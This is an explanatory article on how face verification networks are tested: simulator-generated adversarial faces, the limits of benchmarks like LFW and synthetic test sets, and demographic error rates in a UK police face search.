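# Testing face recognition models with simulator-generated adversarial faces, and why validation datasets miss their weaknesses

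## How face verification works and what a face simulator controls

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. A phone does it when its owner looks at the screen, and an airport gate does it when it compares a traveller with their passport photo. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, distinguish it from identification, where a system searches a gallery of known people for one face. Both tasks now use neural networks. Developers usually judge a network by its score on a fixed test set, a collection of photographs that stays the same for every model.

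Simulated adversarial testing replaces the collection of test photographs with a program that draws faces. The tester controls settings such as head shape, skin, pose and light, and searches through them for faces that the network gets wrong. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) tested networks that score about 99 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, and found many rendered faces that those networks failed to match. What such a failure means depends on how the network compares two images and what the settings change.

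### From two photographs to a decision

Suppose a border gate holds a passport photograph and has just taken a live picture. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps that follow, which are much the same in every modern system. Software first detects the face in each image and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. If it finds no face, the process stops, and NIST counts this separately as a failure to enrol.

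A neural network then turns each aligned face into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Kim and colleagues point out that an embedding blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell which of them led to a particular decision. This is one reason to test these networks by changing the face and observing the result.

To compare two embeddings u and v, the system computes a score. The networks in this line of work use cosine similarity:

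cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so they give 0. The lowest possible score is −1.

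In the last step, the system compares the score with a match threshold, T. It accepts the pair as the same person if the score is at or above T and otherwise rejects it. Grother stresses that the threshold is a policy choice made by the system's owner, and it is meaningful only for its own algorithm. For one pair of photographs of John Lennon, a 2025 algorithm from Paravision produced 0.4118, a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm from NEC produced 0.562, a failed match. The four networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested have thresholds of 0.298, 0.237, 0.292 and 0.294, so only the second would accept a same-person pair that scores 0.27.

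### Two ways of being wrong

A false non-match is a same-person pair that the system rejects. A false match is a different-person pair that it accepts. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, define the two rates as simple proportions:

false non-match rate at T = share of same-person pairs scoring below T

false match rate at T = share of different-person pairs scoring at or above T

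These invented scores illustrate the trade-off between accepting different-person pairs and rejecting same-person pairs by mistake. Ten same-person pairs score 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.18. Ten different-person pairs score 0.33, 0.26, 0.21, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.09.

| Match threshold | False non-matches (of 10) | False matches (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
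| 0.20 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0 |

Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more of the right people. No threshold removes both errors here, because some same-person pairs score lower than some different-person pairs. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40 are both 85 per cent accurate, with 17 of the 20 pairs right, but 0.30 lets a stranger through and 0.40 does not. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a face recognition algorithm's accuracy cannot be expressed as a single percentage, and that the risk attached to each error depends on the use. When a phone rejects its owner, the owner spends a few seconds typing a passcode, which is less serious than the phone unlocking for a thief.

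Testers often choose an acceptable false match rate first. They score a large number of different-person pairs and set the threshold at the score that only that share of the pairs reaches. Then they report the resulting false non-match rate. The acceptable false match rate can be tiny. According to Grother, Apple puts it at about one in a million for Face ID. Measuring rates that small requires many pairs, and NIST's visa photographs supplied on the order of ten billion different-person comparisons for the 2020 report.

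Ruiz and colleagues test only same-person pairs, so every failure they find is a false non-match. They don't test whether a network wrongly accepts strangers.

### A head built from numbers

Their simulator starts from FLAME (Faces Learned with an Articulated Model and Expressions), a three-dimensional face model that turns a short list of numbers into the surface of a head. Li, Bolkart and colleagues introduced FLAME in *Learning a model of facial shape and expression from 4D scans* (2017). Each head is a mesh of 5,023 points, each with three coordinates.

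The part that makes one head differ from another comes from 3,800 scans, of 2,100 women and 1,700 men, in a US and European survey of body shape. Li and colleagues fitted the same mesh to every scan, so that a point on the tip of the nose in one head is on the tip of the nose in all of them. They averaged the fitted heads to get a template. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the heads vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a shape component. A new head is the template plus some amount of each:

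head = average head + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + …

S₁ is a list of displacements, one for each point of the mesh, and β₁ is the number a tester sets. The shape space is linear, meaning that doubling β₁ doubles every displacement. Ninety components capture 98 per cent of the variation among the scans, and 300 capture nearly all of it.

Expression has its own components, which the team learned by recording faces in motion, undoing the rotation of the head and jaw in each frame, subtracting the same person's neutral face, and running the analysis on what was left. A smile is therefore a set of displacements that a tester can add to any head. The jaw, neck and eyeballs turn about joints, and the whole head can rotate. Further corrections stretch the cheeks as the mouth opens and reshape the neck as the head turns. FLAME lacks fine detail because wrinkles and pores do not line up from one person to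 the next, so a generic model of this kind captures them poorly.

FLAME's 2017 version describes only geometry, so Ruiz and colleagues use the texture half of the Basel Face Model for skin. Paysan, Knothe and colleagues built that model from scans of 100 women and 100 men and described it in *A 3D Face Model for Pose and Illumination Invariant Face Recognition*. The texture half works the same way as the geometry, but with colours in place of positions. It has an average colour for each point of the mesh, and components that lighten, darken or tint that average. Most of the 200 people were Europeans and their average age was about 25, so the model's normal range of skin is the range within that group. The Basel model also represents shape and texture independently, and the combined simulator will put any skin on any head, whether or not the two tend to occur together.

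A rendering program, PyTorch3D, then places the coloured head in a scene with a light and a camera, whose positions the tester also sets, and produces a flat image. The network receives this image just as it would a photograph. Paysan and colleagues had already described their face model as a source of unlimited, accurately labelled test images, at any pose and under any lighting, and they distributed a set of 270 renderings with it. Ruiz and colleagues instead let a search algorithm choose the settings, so testing isn't limited to a fixed set of images.

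### What two standard deviations means

Testers usually express the settings in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scanned people vary around the average. A head set to two standard deviations along shape component 1 is the average head moved along that component by twice its standard deviation, with all other components left at zero. In FLAME, the first two shape components roughly control the height and width of the face, so this head has unusual proportions but otherwise average features. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, as these models assume, about 95 per cent of people lie between −2 and +2 on any one component, and about one in 44 lies above +2.

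Ruiz and colleagues keep every shape and texture coefficient in their main experiments within two standard deviations of average. That is a modest range for a single coefficient, but their first search varied 30 together, 15 for shape and 15 for texture. If the 30 are treated as independent and normally distributed, roughly a quarter of the faces that the model generates at random would have all of them within the range. Fewer than one in 10²⁶ would have all of them more than 1.5 standard deviations from average. The search may still produce such a face, even though nobody will ever have it.

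### Pairs with a known answer

To make a same-person pair, the tester fixes shape, texture and expression, renders the head from the front, turns it, and renders it again. Turning the head left or right changes its yaw, up to a full profile. Nothing that defines the person changes, so the correct answer is always "same person."

Photographs can be labeled with the wrong identity. In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshot collection in its verification tests with one whose identity labels were much more reliable, and Grother and colleagues report that this substantially lowered false non-match rates. Some of the errors that earlier editions had attributed to algorithms were labeling errors. A simulator avoids this problem, at least for same-person pairs. Different-person pairs are harder to label, since someone would have to decide how far apart two sets of shape numbers must be to count as two people.

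Varying yaw is a demanding test. Grother shows that both error rates rise as the head turns, and describes face recognition as a technology for use within a "capture envelope". In one example, the limits are 5 degrees of yaw or pitch (nodding) and 8 degrees of roll (tilting sideways). The best current algorithms can work far outside those limits. In a 2026 trial of ten of them, a search using a full-profile photograph of Grother found a 2004 portrait of him among those of 12 million other people.

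### Average risk and worst-case risk

To make the usual adversarial example, an attacker takes a real photograph that a network handles correctly and uses an algorithm to find a small change to the pixels that makes the network err. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. It looks like noise, and a camera would be unlikely to produce it by accident. Ruiz and colleagues add no noise to the image. They use a simulator and change only settings that correspond to something in a scene, such as nose length, skin tone or head angle. They also suspect that the failures form connected regions of settings, whereas pixel-level methods look for single points.

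Two formulas separate what a test set measures from what a search looks for. Write ρ for a full list of simulator parameters, and ℓ(ρ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the images those parameters produce. Then

average risk = E[ℓ(ρ)], with ρ drawn from a distribution a

worst-case risk = max ℓ(ρ), over every ρ in the allowed set C

E stands for the expected value, the mean over many draws. The average loss on a test set estimates this mean, the average risk, for whatever mix of people, cameras and lighting produced the photographs. A search instead looks for the worst case, the ρ with the highest loss. Ruiz and colleagues use an easier goal than finding the true maximum. They stop at any ρ where the loss is high enough to count as an error, which in verification means a same-person pair whose similarity has dropped below the match threshold.

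The average risk and the worst-case risk can differ greatly. If each error scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0, and one setting in a thousand makes the network fail, the average risk is 0.001 and the worst-case risk is 1. A tester who draws a thousand settings at random still has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of missing every failure, which is the practical reason to search for failures instead. Finding one proves that the worst case is bad, but it does not show how often people at a real gate would meet it, because the maximum does not depend on the distribution a.

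Real photographs also depend on parameters, such as face, pose, lens and light. Ruiz and colleagues divide these into factors a tester can name, such as camera position, and factors nobody has identified. Photographers can control the first kind only with great effort and the second not at all, so nobody can search real faces directly for the maximum loss. Testers have to search the simulator's parameters instead. The results are informative about real faces only if simulator settings that give a high loss tend to correspond to real scenes that also give a high loss, which Ruiz and colleagues call "a moderately strong assumption".

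## What a 99 per cent score on a fixed test set leaves untested

The networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested scored 99 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built it from news photographs, as they describe in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007). Many earlier collections came from laboratories, where researchers set the pose and lighting. Huang and colleagues objected that this takes a great deal of labour and that nobody knows what mix of conditions to aim for, such as how many people should have beards or wear sunglasses. So they used existing pictures and accepted whatever variation those contained.

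The test consists of 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. For each same-person pair, Huang and colleagues picked a random person with at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's photographs at random. For each different-person pair, they picked two people and one photograph of each. They divided the pairs into ten groups. A developer finds the match threshold that works best on nine groups, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this for each group. The score is the average share of correct answers. An LFW score therefore depends on a threshold chosen to get the most pairs right, which may be far looser than a border agency would allow.

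Only 1,680 of the 5,749 people in LFW have two or more photographs. The other 4,069 can appear in different-person pairs but never in a same-person pair, so an LFW score does not measure whether a network would recognise them in a second picture.

### Who and what LFW leaves out

The home page for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) lists the dataset's gaps. LFW has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnic groups barely appear or don't appear at all. Few of its images have poor lighting, extreme poses, low resolution or heavily covered faces. Its makers add that LFW is too small to show that a product has been tested thoroughly, and that they published it to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

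LFW has few side views because the team selected its faces with Viola-Jones, an early face detector that tends to miss faces turned to the side. They ran it over the news pictures and kept only the faces it found. In a 2016 survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues report that most LFW faces are within 20 degrees of frontal. Ruiz and colleagues turn their rendered heads as far as a full profile, so they test poses that LFW hardly contains.

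### Why the scores are so high

By 2015 Google's FaceNet had reached 99.63 per cent on LFW, which is 22 errors in 6,000 pairs. Five of the 22 were pairs that LFW had mislabelled and the network had classified correctly. One of the other 17 included a photograph of Nicole Kidman in the artificial nose she wore to play Virginia Woolf, and Learned-Miller and colleagues doubted whether anyone should keep training a network until it gets that pair right.

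More recent networks have almost no room left to improve their LFW scores. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 99.79 per cent across 15 of them. The best made about 11 errors and the worst about 16, a gap so small that LFW is of little use for ranking them. LFW's home page now lists seven mislabelled same-person pairs in the test, so roughly half of those errors may be correct answers. Researchers still use LFW as an entry test. *Position* (2026), which examines whether age-estimation networks can also recognise people, treats it as the easiest setting, on the grounds that a network that fails there will fail on anything harder.

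Many LFW pairs are easy. *Cross-Age LFW* (Zheng, Deng and Hu, 2017) tests a rule that never compares two faces feature by feature. It labels a pair "different" if the two people differ in gender or race, or if their estimated ages are more than ten years apart, and "same" otherwise. It labels 86.23 per cent of LFW pairs correctly. Two strangers drawn at random often differ in at least one of these ways, while two news photographs of one person were usually taken within a few years of each other. The average age gap is 4.94 years in same-person pairs and 14.85 in different-person pairs.

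Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2009 result in which people who saw the pictures with the face cut out, leaving only parts of the hair, body and background, still scored 94.27 per cent. They had some advantage over a computer, since many of the people in LFW are celebrities. A network that scores 99.8 per cent is plainly doing more than applying a rule about age and gender, but most of the pairs it gets right do little to test how well it compares faces.

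The number of pairs also limits what the test can measure. *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Liao, 2014) points out that 3,000 different-person pairs are too few to measure low false match rates reliably. A network with a false match rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 3,000) of making no mistakes on them, so even a perfect result can't rule out that rate. Apple's figure for Face ID is one in 1,000,000. Liao compares LFW's photographs in many more combinations, which gives about 47 million different-person comparisons in each trial. This allows a much finer measurement of false matches, but only for the same people in the same kind of photograph.

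A verification score is also a poor guide to identification. Learned-Miller and colleagues imagine an office security system with photographs of 901 people. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time would typically match a new picture to the correct person and to about nine of the other 900. If it then picked the correct person from those ten half the time, which their survey calls "already quite impressive", it would identify only half the people. Police searches are also identification tasks, and the error rates of one such search became known only after police had started using it.

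### Harder collections of photographs

As LFW scores approached 100 per cent, researchers built datasets that keep its format but vary something that is nearly constant in LFW. Wu and colleagues ran the same 15 networks on four of these datasets and counted how many people appear in each one's test pairs.

| Test set | What it varies | People in the pairs | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
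| LFW | nothing in particular | 4,281 | 99.79 |
| CFP-FP | frontal against profile view | 500 | 98.91 |
| AgeDB-30 | age, with gaps of about 30 years | 388 | 98.05 |
| CALFW | age, with strangers of the same gender and race | 2,996 | 96.09 |
| CPLFW | head pose | 2,296 | 94.04 |

Zheng and colleagues built Cross-Age LFW (CALFW) to remove the differences in age, gender and race that their simple rule relies on. They had 300 volunteers search the web for pictures of the people in LFW at different ages, adding words such as "young" and "childhood" to the names. The average age gap in same-person pairs rose to 16.61 years, close to the 16.14 years in different-person pairs, so the gap no longer reveals whether two pictures show the same person. The methods they tried in 2017 were 10 to 17 per cent less accurate on CALFW than on LFW, but for the 15 networks in the table the difference is less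 than four points.

Two larger collections, IJB-B and IJB-C, cover a wider range of capture conditions. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes IJB-B as 1,845 people in 21,798 still images and 55,026 video frames, with annotations for skin tone and face coverings. IJB-C has 3,531 people, a broader range of occupations and ethnic backgrounds, and more partly hidden faces. Tests on both sets combine several images of a person before making a comparison, as a system with a video camera might.

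Wu and colleagues thought that researchers had overlooked several natural difficulties, including facial hair and brightness. To test these two, they used MORPH, a collection of police mugshots with frontal poses, neutral expressions, steady indoor light and grey backgrounds. The networks scored about 99.8 per cent on 6,000 random pairs from MORPH, as they do on LFW. The researchers then built two sets of deliberately chosen pairs. In Hadrian, same-person pairs show a man clean-shaven and fully bearded, while different-person pairs show two bearded men. Average accuracy fell to 92.62 per cent. In Eclipse, same-person pairs combine a dark photograph with a bright one, while different-person pairs are both dark or both bright. Average accuracy was 82.81 per cent. On a third set, of identical twins photographed at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, it was 71.56 per cent.

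Some of this drop comes from how the team chose the pairs. For Eclipse, they ran a recognition network over the candidates and kept the 1,000 hardest same-person pairs and the 1,000 hardest different-person pairs in each demographic group, before a final check by eye. The 82.81 per cent is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on badly exposed photographs in general. But the hard pairs were already in the mugshot collection, and a random draw of 6,000 pairs did not reveal them.

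### Failures that are rare and failures that are absent

Suppose that a network fails on one particular kind of same-person pair, and that one same-person pair in 10,000 is of that kind. The chance that 3,000 randomly drawn same-person pairs include none of them is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

So about three test sets in four would miss the weakness. A tester would need about 30,000 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that fails. A single failing pair would lower the score on 6,000 pairs by less than 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice. At the same failure rate, an airport that checked 100,000 travellers a day would wrongly reject about ten of them.

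That calculation is too generous because it treats every pair as independent. Wu and colleagues found that one photograph can appear in up to 12 pairs in LFW and 28 in AgeDB-30. If a failure depends on a trait of the person, such as an unusual face shape, the chance of catching it depends on how many people the set contains. LFW's same-person pairs can include at most 1,680 people. A random group of that size has about an 85 per cent chance of including nobody with a trait that one person in 10,000 has.

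Collecting more photographs will eventually capture rare combinations of conditions, but not those that the collection method excludes, however many pairs the tester draws. Ten times as many news photographs, filtered through the same face detector, would still contain few side views.

The harder sets fill some of these gaps, but they mostly vary one factor at a time, and each factor was chosen in advance. CFP-FP has profile views, and Eclipse has dark and bright faces that look more or less straight at the camera. A network that failed only on dark profile views could do well on both. Testing every combination of ten factors with five levels each would take 9,765,625 cases. Learned-Miller and colleagues argue that there are too many sources of variation for a controlled laboratory database to cover. The largest such database, CMU Multi-PIE, has more than 750,000 images. A network may also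 fail on faces that resemble its training images, since experiments on object recognition have found failures inside the training range.

Even if a collection includes a failure, cleaning may remove it. When Wu and colleagues assembled Hadrian and Eclipse, they discarded every same-person pair with a similarity below 0.3, because such a low score might mean that one photograph had the wrong name. The precaution was sensible, and a later check by eye still found 44 pairs in Hadrian with identity errors. But some of the discarded pairs may have had correct labels, and those would have been the network's worst false non-matches. The networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested all have match thresholds below 0.3. Scores from different networks aren't directly comparable, but a cut at that level could remove the kind of failure they were searching for. A tester with a simulator can keep such a pair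 because its label is certain.

### One score for many causes

The two photographs in an LFW pair usually differ in several ways, such as pose, light, expression and camera. When a network gets the pair wrong, the tester can't tell which difference caused the error. The accuracy figure counts all errors together, whatever their cause and whether they are false matches or false non-matches.

An average score can conceal large differences between groups. One version of ArcFace, a widely used method for training recognition networks, scored 81.73 per cent on Eclipse in tests by Wu and colleagues. That average combines 95.00 per cent for African American men, 93.53 for white men, 73.33 for African American women and 65.33 for white women. The selection of pairs probably explains part of the spread. The team took the hardest pairs from an initial 7,000 same-person candidates for white women but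 only 1,808 for African American men, and the hardest thousand in a larger pool will tend to be harder. The figures are therefore weak evidence about which group the network recognises least accurately.

Some test sets measure accuracy separately for different groups. *FaceX-Zoo* (2021), a software toolkit for face recognition, includes one called RFW, which has four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. This works only for categories labelled in advance, with enough pairs in each. LFW's makers say that their collection is too small for strong conclusions about subgroups. A narrower subgroup, such as older women in poor light, would contain almost no pairs.

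### Fixed sets of synthetic faces

A test set can also contain synthetic images. Generative models, networks that learn from images to produce new ones from a vector of numbers, can now make many pictures of a person who doesn't exist. Researchers turned to them mainly to protect privacy. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 synthetic collections and found that the original distributors had withdrawn many of the best-known collections of real faces, which they had gathered from the web without consent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues considered synthetic test sets less reliable than real ones at the time.

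Borsukiewicz and Lunghi's team examined that question directly in a 2026 study. They tested 24 recognition networks, seven of them trained only on synthetic faces, on 12 synthetic sets and 7 real ones (LFW, CPLFW, CALFW, AgeDB-30, CFP-FP, IJB-B and IJB-C). From each synthetic set, they randomly drew 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs, following LFW's format. They then compared the networks' performance on synthetic and real faces.

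They used two measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the networks' scores on the two sets lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if the line falls. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order in which the two sets place the networks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's positions in the two rankings. With 24 networks, a ρ of 0.87 corresponds to a typical shift of three or four places.

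The team calculated both correlations for four error measures. One is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent. The other three are false non-match rates, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100, one in 1,000, or none. The averages below cover all four measures and all seven real sets.

| Synthetic set | Pearson, average | Pearson, zero false matches | Rank correlation, average |
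|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.46 | −0.44 | −0.52 |

The two best sets, which were made for training networks, agree with the real ones about as well as the real ones agree with each other. One of them, MorphFace, combines a generative model with a three-dimensional face model built on FLAME, the same head geometry that Ruiz and colleagues use. The two worst sets in the table were designed for evaluation. One of these, ControlFace10k, has 3,336 invented people, each shown in a frontal view and two profiles. Its negative correlations mean that networks that do better on photographs tend to do worse on it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to invented people who look too much alike. When networks give high similarity scores to different invented people, the labels no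 longer match differences that a network could reasonably learn to see.

A realistic-looking synthetic set is not necessarily a good test. The team measured the domain gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the mean and spread of network features from two sets of images. A lower distance means a closer resemblance. The sets with the largest distances did badly as tests. But CemiFace, with distances of 26 to 58 from the real sets, had an average rank correlation of only 0.65, while Vec2Face, at 52 to 92, reached 0.87.

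Synthetic and real sets agree least when no false matches are allowed. MorphFace's Pearson correlation falls from 0.98 for the equal error rate to 0.78 at this setting, and its false non-match rates differ from those on real sets by an average of about 24 percentage points. This is partly because the threshold must be above the score of the most similar different-person pair, so a single lookalike or wrong label can change the result substantially. Real sets disagree more with one another at this setting too. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also suspect that synthetic sets contain an unnatural number of very similar strangers. Synthetic sets are least dependable at the extremes, which matter most to a tester looking for worst cases.

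### What agreement with real test sets can show

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose requiring future synthetic sets to pass a similar comparison. For accuracy, they suggest that both correlations exceed 0.9 and that a new set disagree with the real ones no more than the real ones disagree among themselves. This is a reasonable way to check that a set measures face recognition at all, and ControlFace10k shows why such a check is needed. It also supports their conclusion that MorphFace and Vec2Face can replace photographs when researchers compare one network with another.

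The comparison doesn't show that either set would reveal a weakness that photographs miss, because both correlations depend only on how the networks differ from one another. Suppose all 24 networks fail on dark profile views. If pairs of that kind replaced 1 per cent of the easy pairs in a synthetic set, every network's accuracy would drop by about one percentage point, and both correlations would stay the same even though the set had exposed a weakness.

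If the networks that do best on LFW had a weakness that the others lacked, a synthetic set that exposed it would rank the networks differently, and its correlation with the real sets would fall. Nobody could tell from the correlation alone whether the set had exposed a real weakness or was badly made. Someone would have to look at the pairs the networks got wrong and judge whether the labels were right and the faces plausible.

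Synthetic sets may also have the same gaps as sets of real photographs. Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* that researchers used public collections of real faces to develop the generators in the comparison. A generator trained on few dark profile views will probably produce few of them unless someone requests them.

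Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose building future synthetic pairs under explicit constraints on the person and the capture conditions, so that a tester could target pose, age or covered faces. This would help with combinations that are missing from photographs, but the tester would still have to think of them before seeing where a particular network fails. Testing 3,000 random synthetic pairs would miss a one-in-10,000 failure just as often as testing 3,000 random photographs does.

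## A police face search whose error rates were measured after deployment

In December 2025 the UK government published error rates for a face search that police had been using for years. The search compares a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain, in a database shared by forces across the UK. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the search was added to this Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021, and police run about 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software, which comes from Cognitec. At one setting, 0.04 per cent of searches for white volunteers produced a false match, compared with 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women.

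### Searching one face against many

Verification takes one comparison. A police search compares one picture, the probe, with every picture in a database and returns a list of the closest faces. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), two settings control that list: its maximum length, and a match threshold that a face must exceed to appear on it. The false positive rate covers only searches for people who are not in the database, where every face returned is wrong:

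false positive rate at T = share of these searches that return at least one face scoring above T

Every picture in the database is another chance of a false match. If f is the chance that two strangers' pictures match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N pictures returns at least one wrong face with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

An error rate that is negligible on a phone can be a serious problem in a police search. At Apple's figure for Face ID, one in a million, about 16 per cent of searches of 180,000 pictures would return a wrong face, as would practically every search of 19 million. These estimates assume that comparisons are independent, which isn't true in practice, because a probe that resembles one stranger tends to resemble others.

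NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. It added a custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, divided about equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture had been left out.

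With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91 per cent. Like a high score on LFW, this result leaves a lot untested, since it covers only searches for people who are in the database. Police often don't know whether the person they are looking for is in it.

### Error rates by group

The table gives NPL's false positive rates, in per cent, at four thresholds.

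| Person in the probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

At 0.80 the software found 99.0 per cent of the volunteers who were in the database. The pooled false positive rate of 2.7 per cent is an average over groups with very different rates, so someone who saw only these two figures might reasonably approve the system without knowing how unevenly its errors fell. Black women were about 16 per cent of the volunteers in the six groups, but multiplying each group's rate by its size shows that they account for nearly 60 per cent of the false positives. White volunteers were 45 per cent of the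 total and account for about 1 per cent. The 5.5 per cent rate for Black people as a whole is also misleading, since it combines 9.9 per cent for women with 0.4 per cent for men.

The pooled rate also depends on whose pictures police search for. When NPL recalculated it at a threshold of 0.70 with equal numbers of probes from all six groups, 34 per cent of searches returned a wrong face. The rate fell to 13 per cent when the probes were in proportion to arrests, about 69 per cent of which are of white men. The software was the same in both calculations, and the rate for Black women remained 71.6 per cent.

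Press reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but the ratio falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The rate for all white volunteers, 0.04 per cent, has a standard error of 0.04 points, as it would if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 points, so their true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 15 per cent. The difference between groups is still far too large to be explained by chance. The false positive rate also differed by age. It was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

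Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the software miss more of the people it should find. At 0.85 it still found 97.4 per cent of the volunteers who were in the database. At 0.90 it made no false positives but found only 91.9 per cent. At that threshold it missed 17 per cent of searches for Black men and 1 per cent of searches for Asian men.

A false positive puts people in the database at risk, not the unknown person in the probe, because they may become suspects for resembling someone else. NPL found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so a group with a high false positive rate also makes up more of the innocent people on the candidate lists. According to NPL, the mix of probes can affect the demographic balance of those lists more than the algorithm does.

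### Who knew, and when

According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released this version of its software in 2020 and has updated it several times since. NIST had begun measuring demographic differences in face recognition in late 2019, so the issue was known before the police upgraded.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey reconstructed much of what followed. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the upgraded search returned seven times as many correct matches, but that false positives were more common for women than for men and performance varied across racial groups. NPL's volunteer photographs also date from 2022, when the Metropolitan Police collected them for a test of a different company's algorithm, described in *Operational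 Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The government commissioned NPL's test of the national search in winter 2023.

Police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. The NPCC acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

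Some of the lost leads were presumably wrong, but nobody has published how many. NPL's figures suggest that a higher threshold loses few correct matches, but its test used sharp pictures of volunteers, usually facing the camera, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police search with stills from CCTV, doorbells and phones, and correct matches may score much lower when the images are poor. If so, the forces had a legitimate operational complaint, even though the tool was biased.

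The public learned of NPL's findings about 15 months after police chiefs did. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run around 375,000 searches in that time. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the findings only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), ICO deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

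The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the search finds a person who is in the database more than 99 per cent of the time. In NPL's results, the search reaches that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, but not at 0.85. If the Home Office was quoting those results, police were using a threshold in the range where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office itself says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

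### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. A trained operator looks at the returned faces, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before NPL's test. As of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, according to the NPCC documents.

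NPL measured only the algorithm, so its results don't show how many errors officers catch. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes an error that officers missed in January 2026. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police held him for nearly ten hours, and he is claiming damages. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested spent 17 months in custody.

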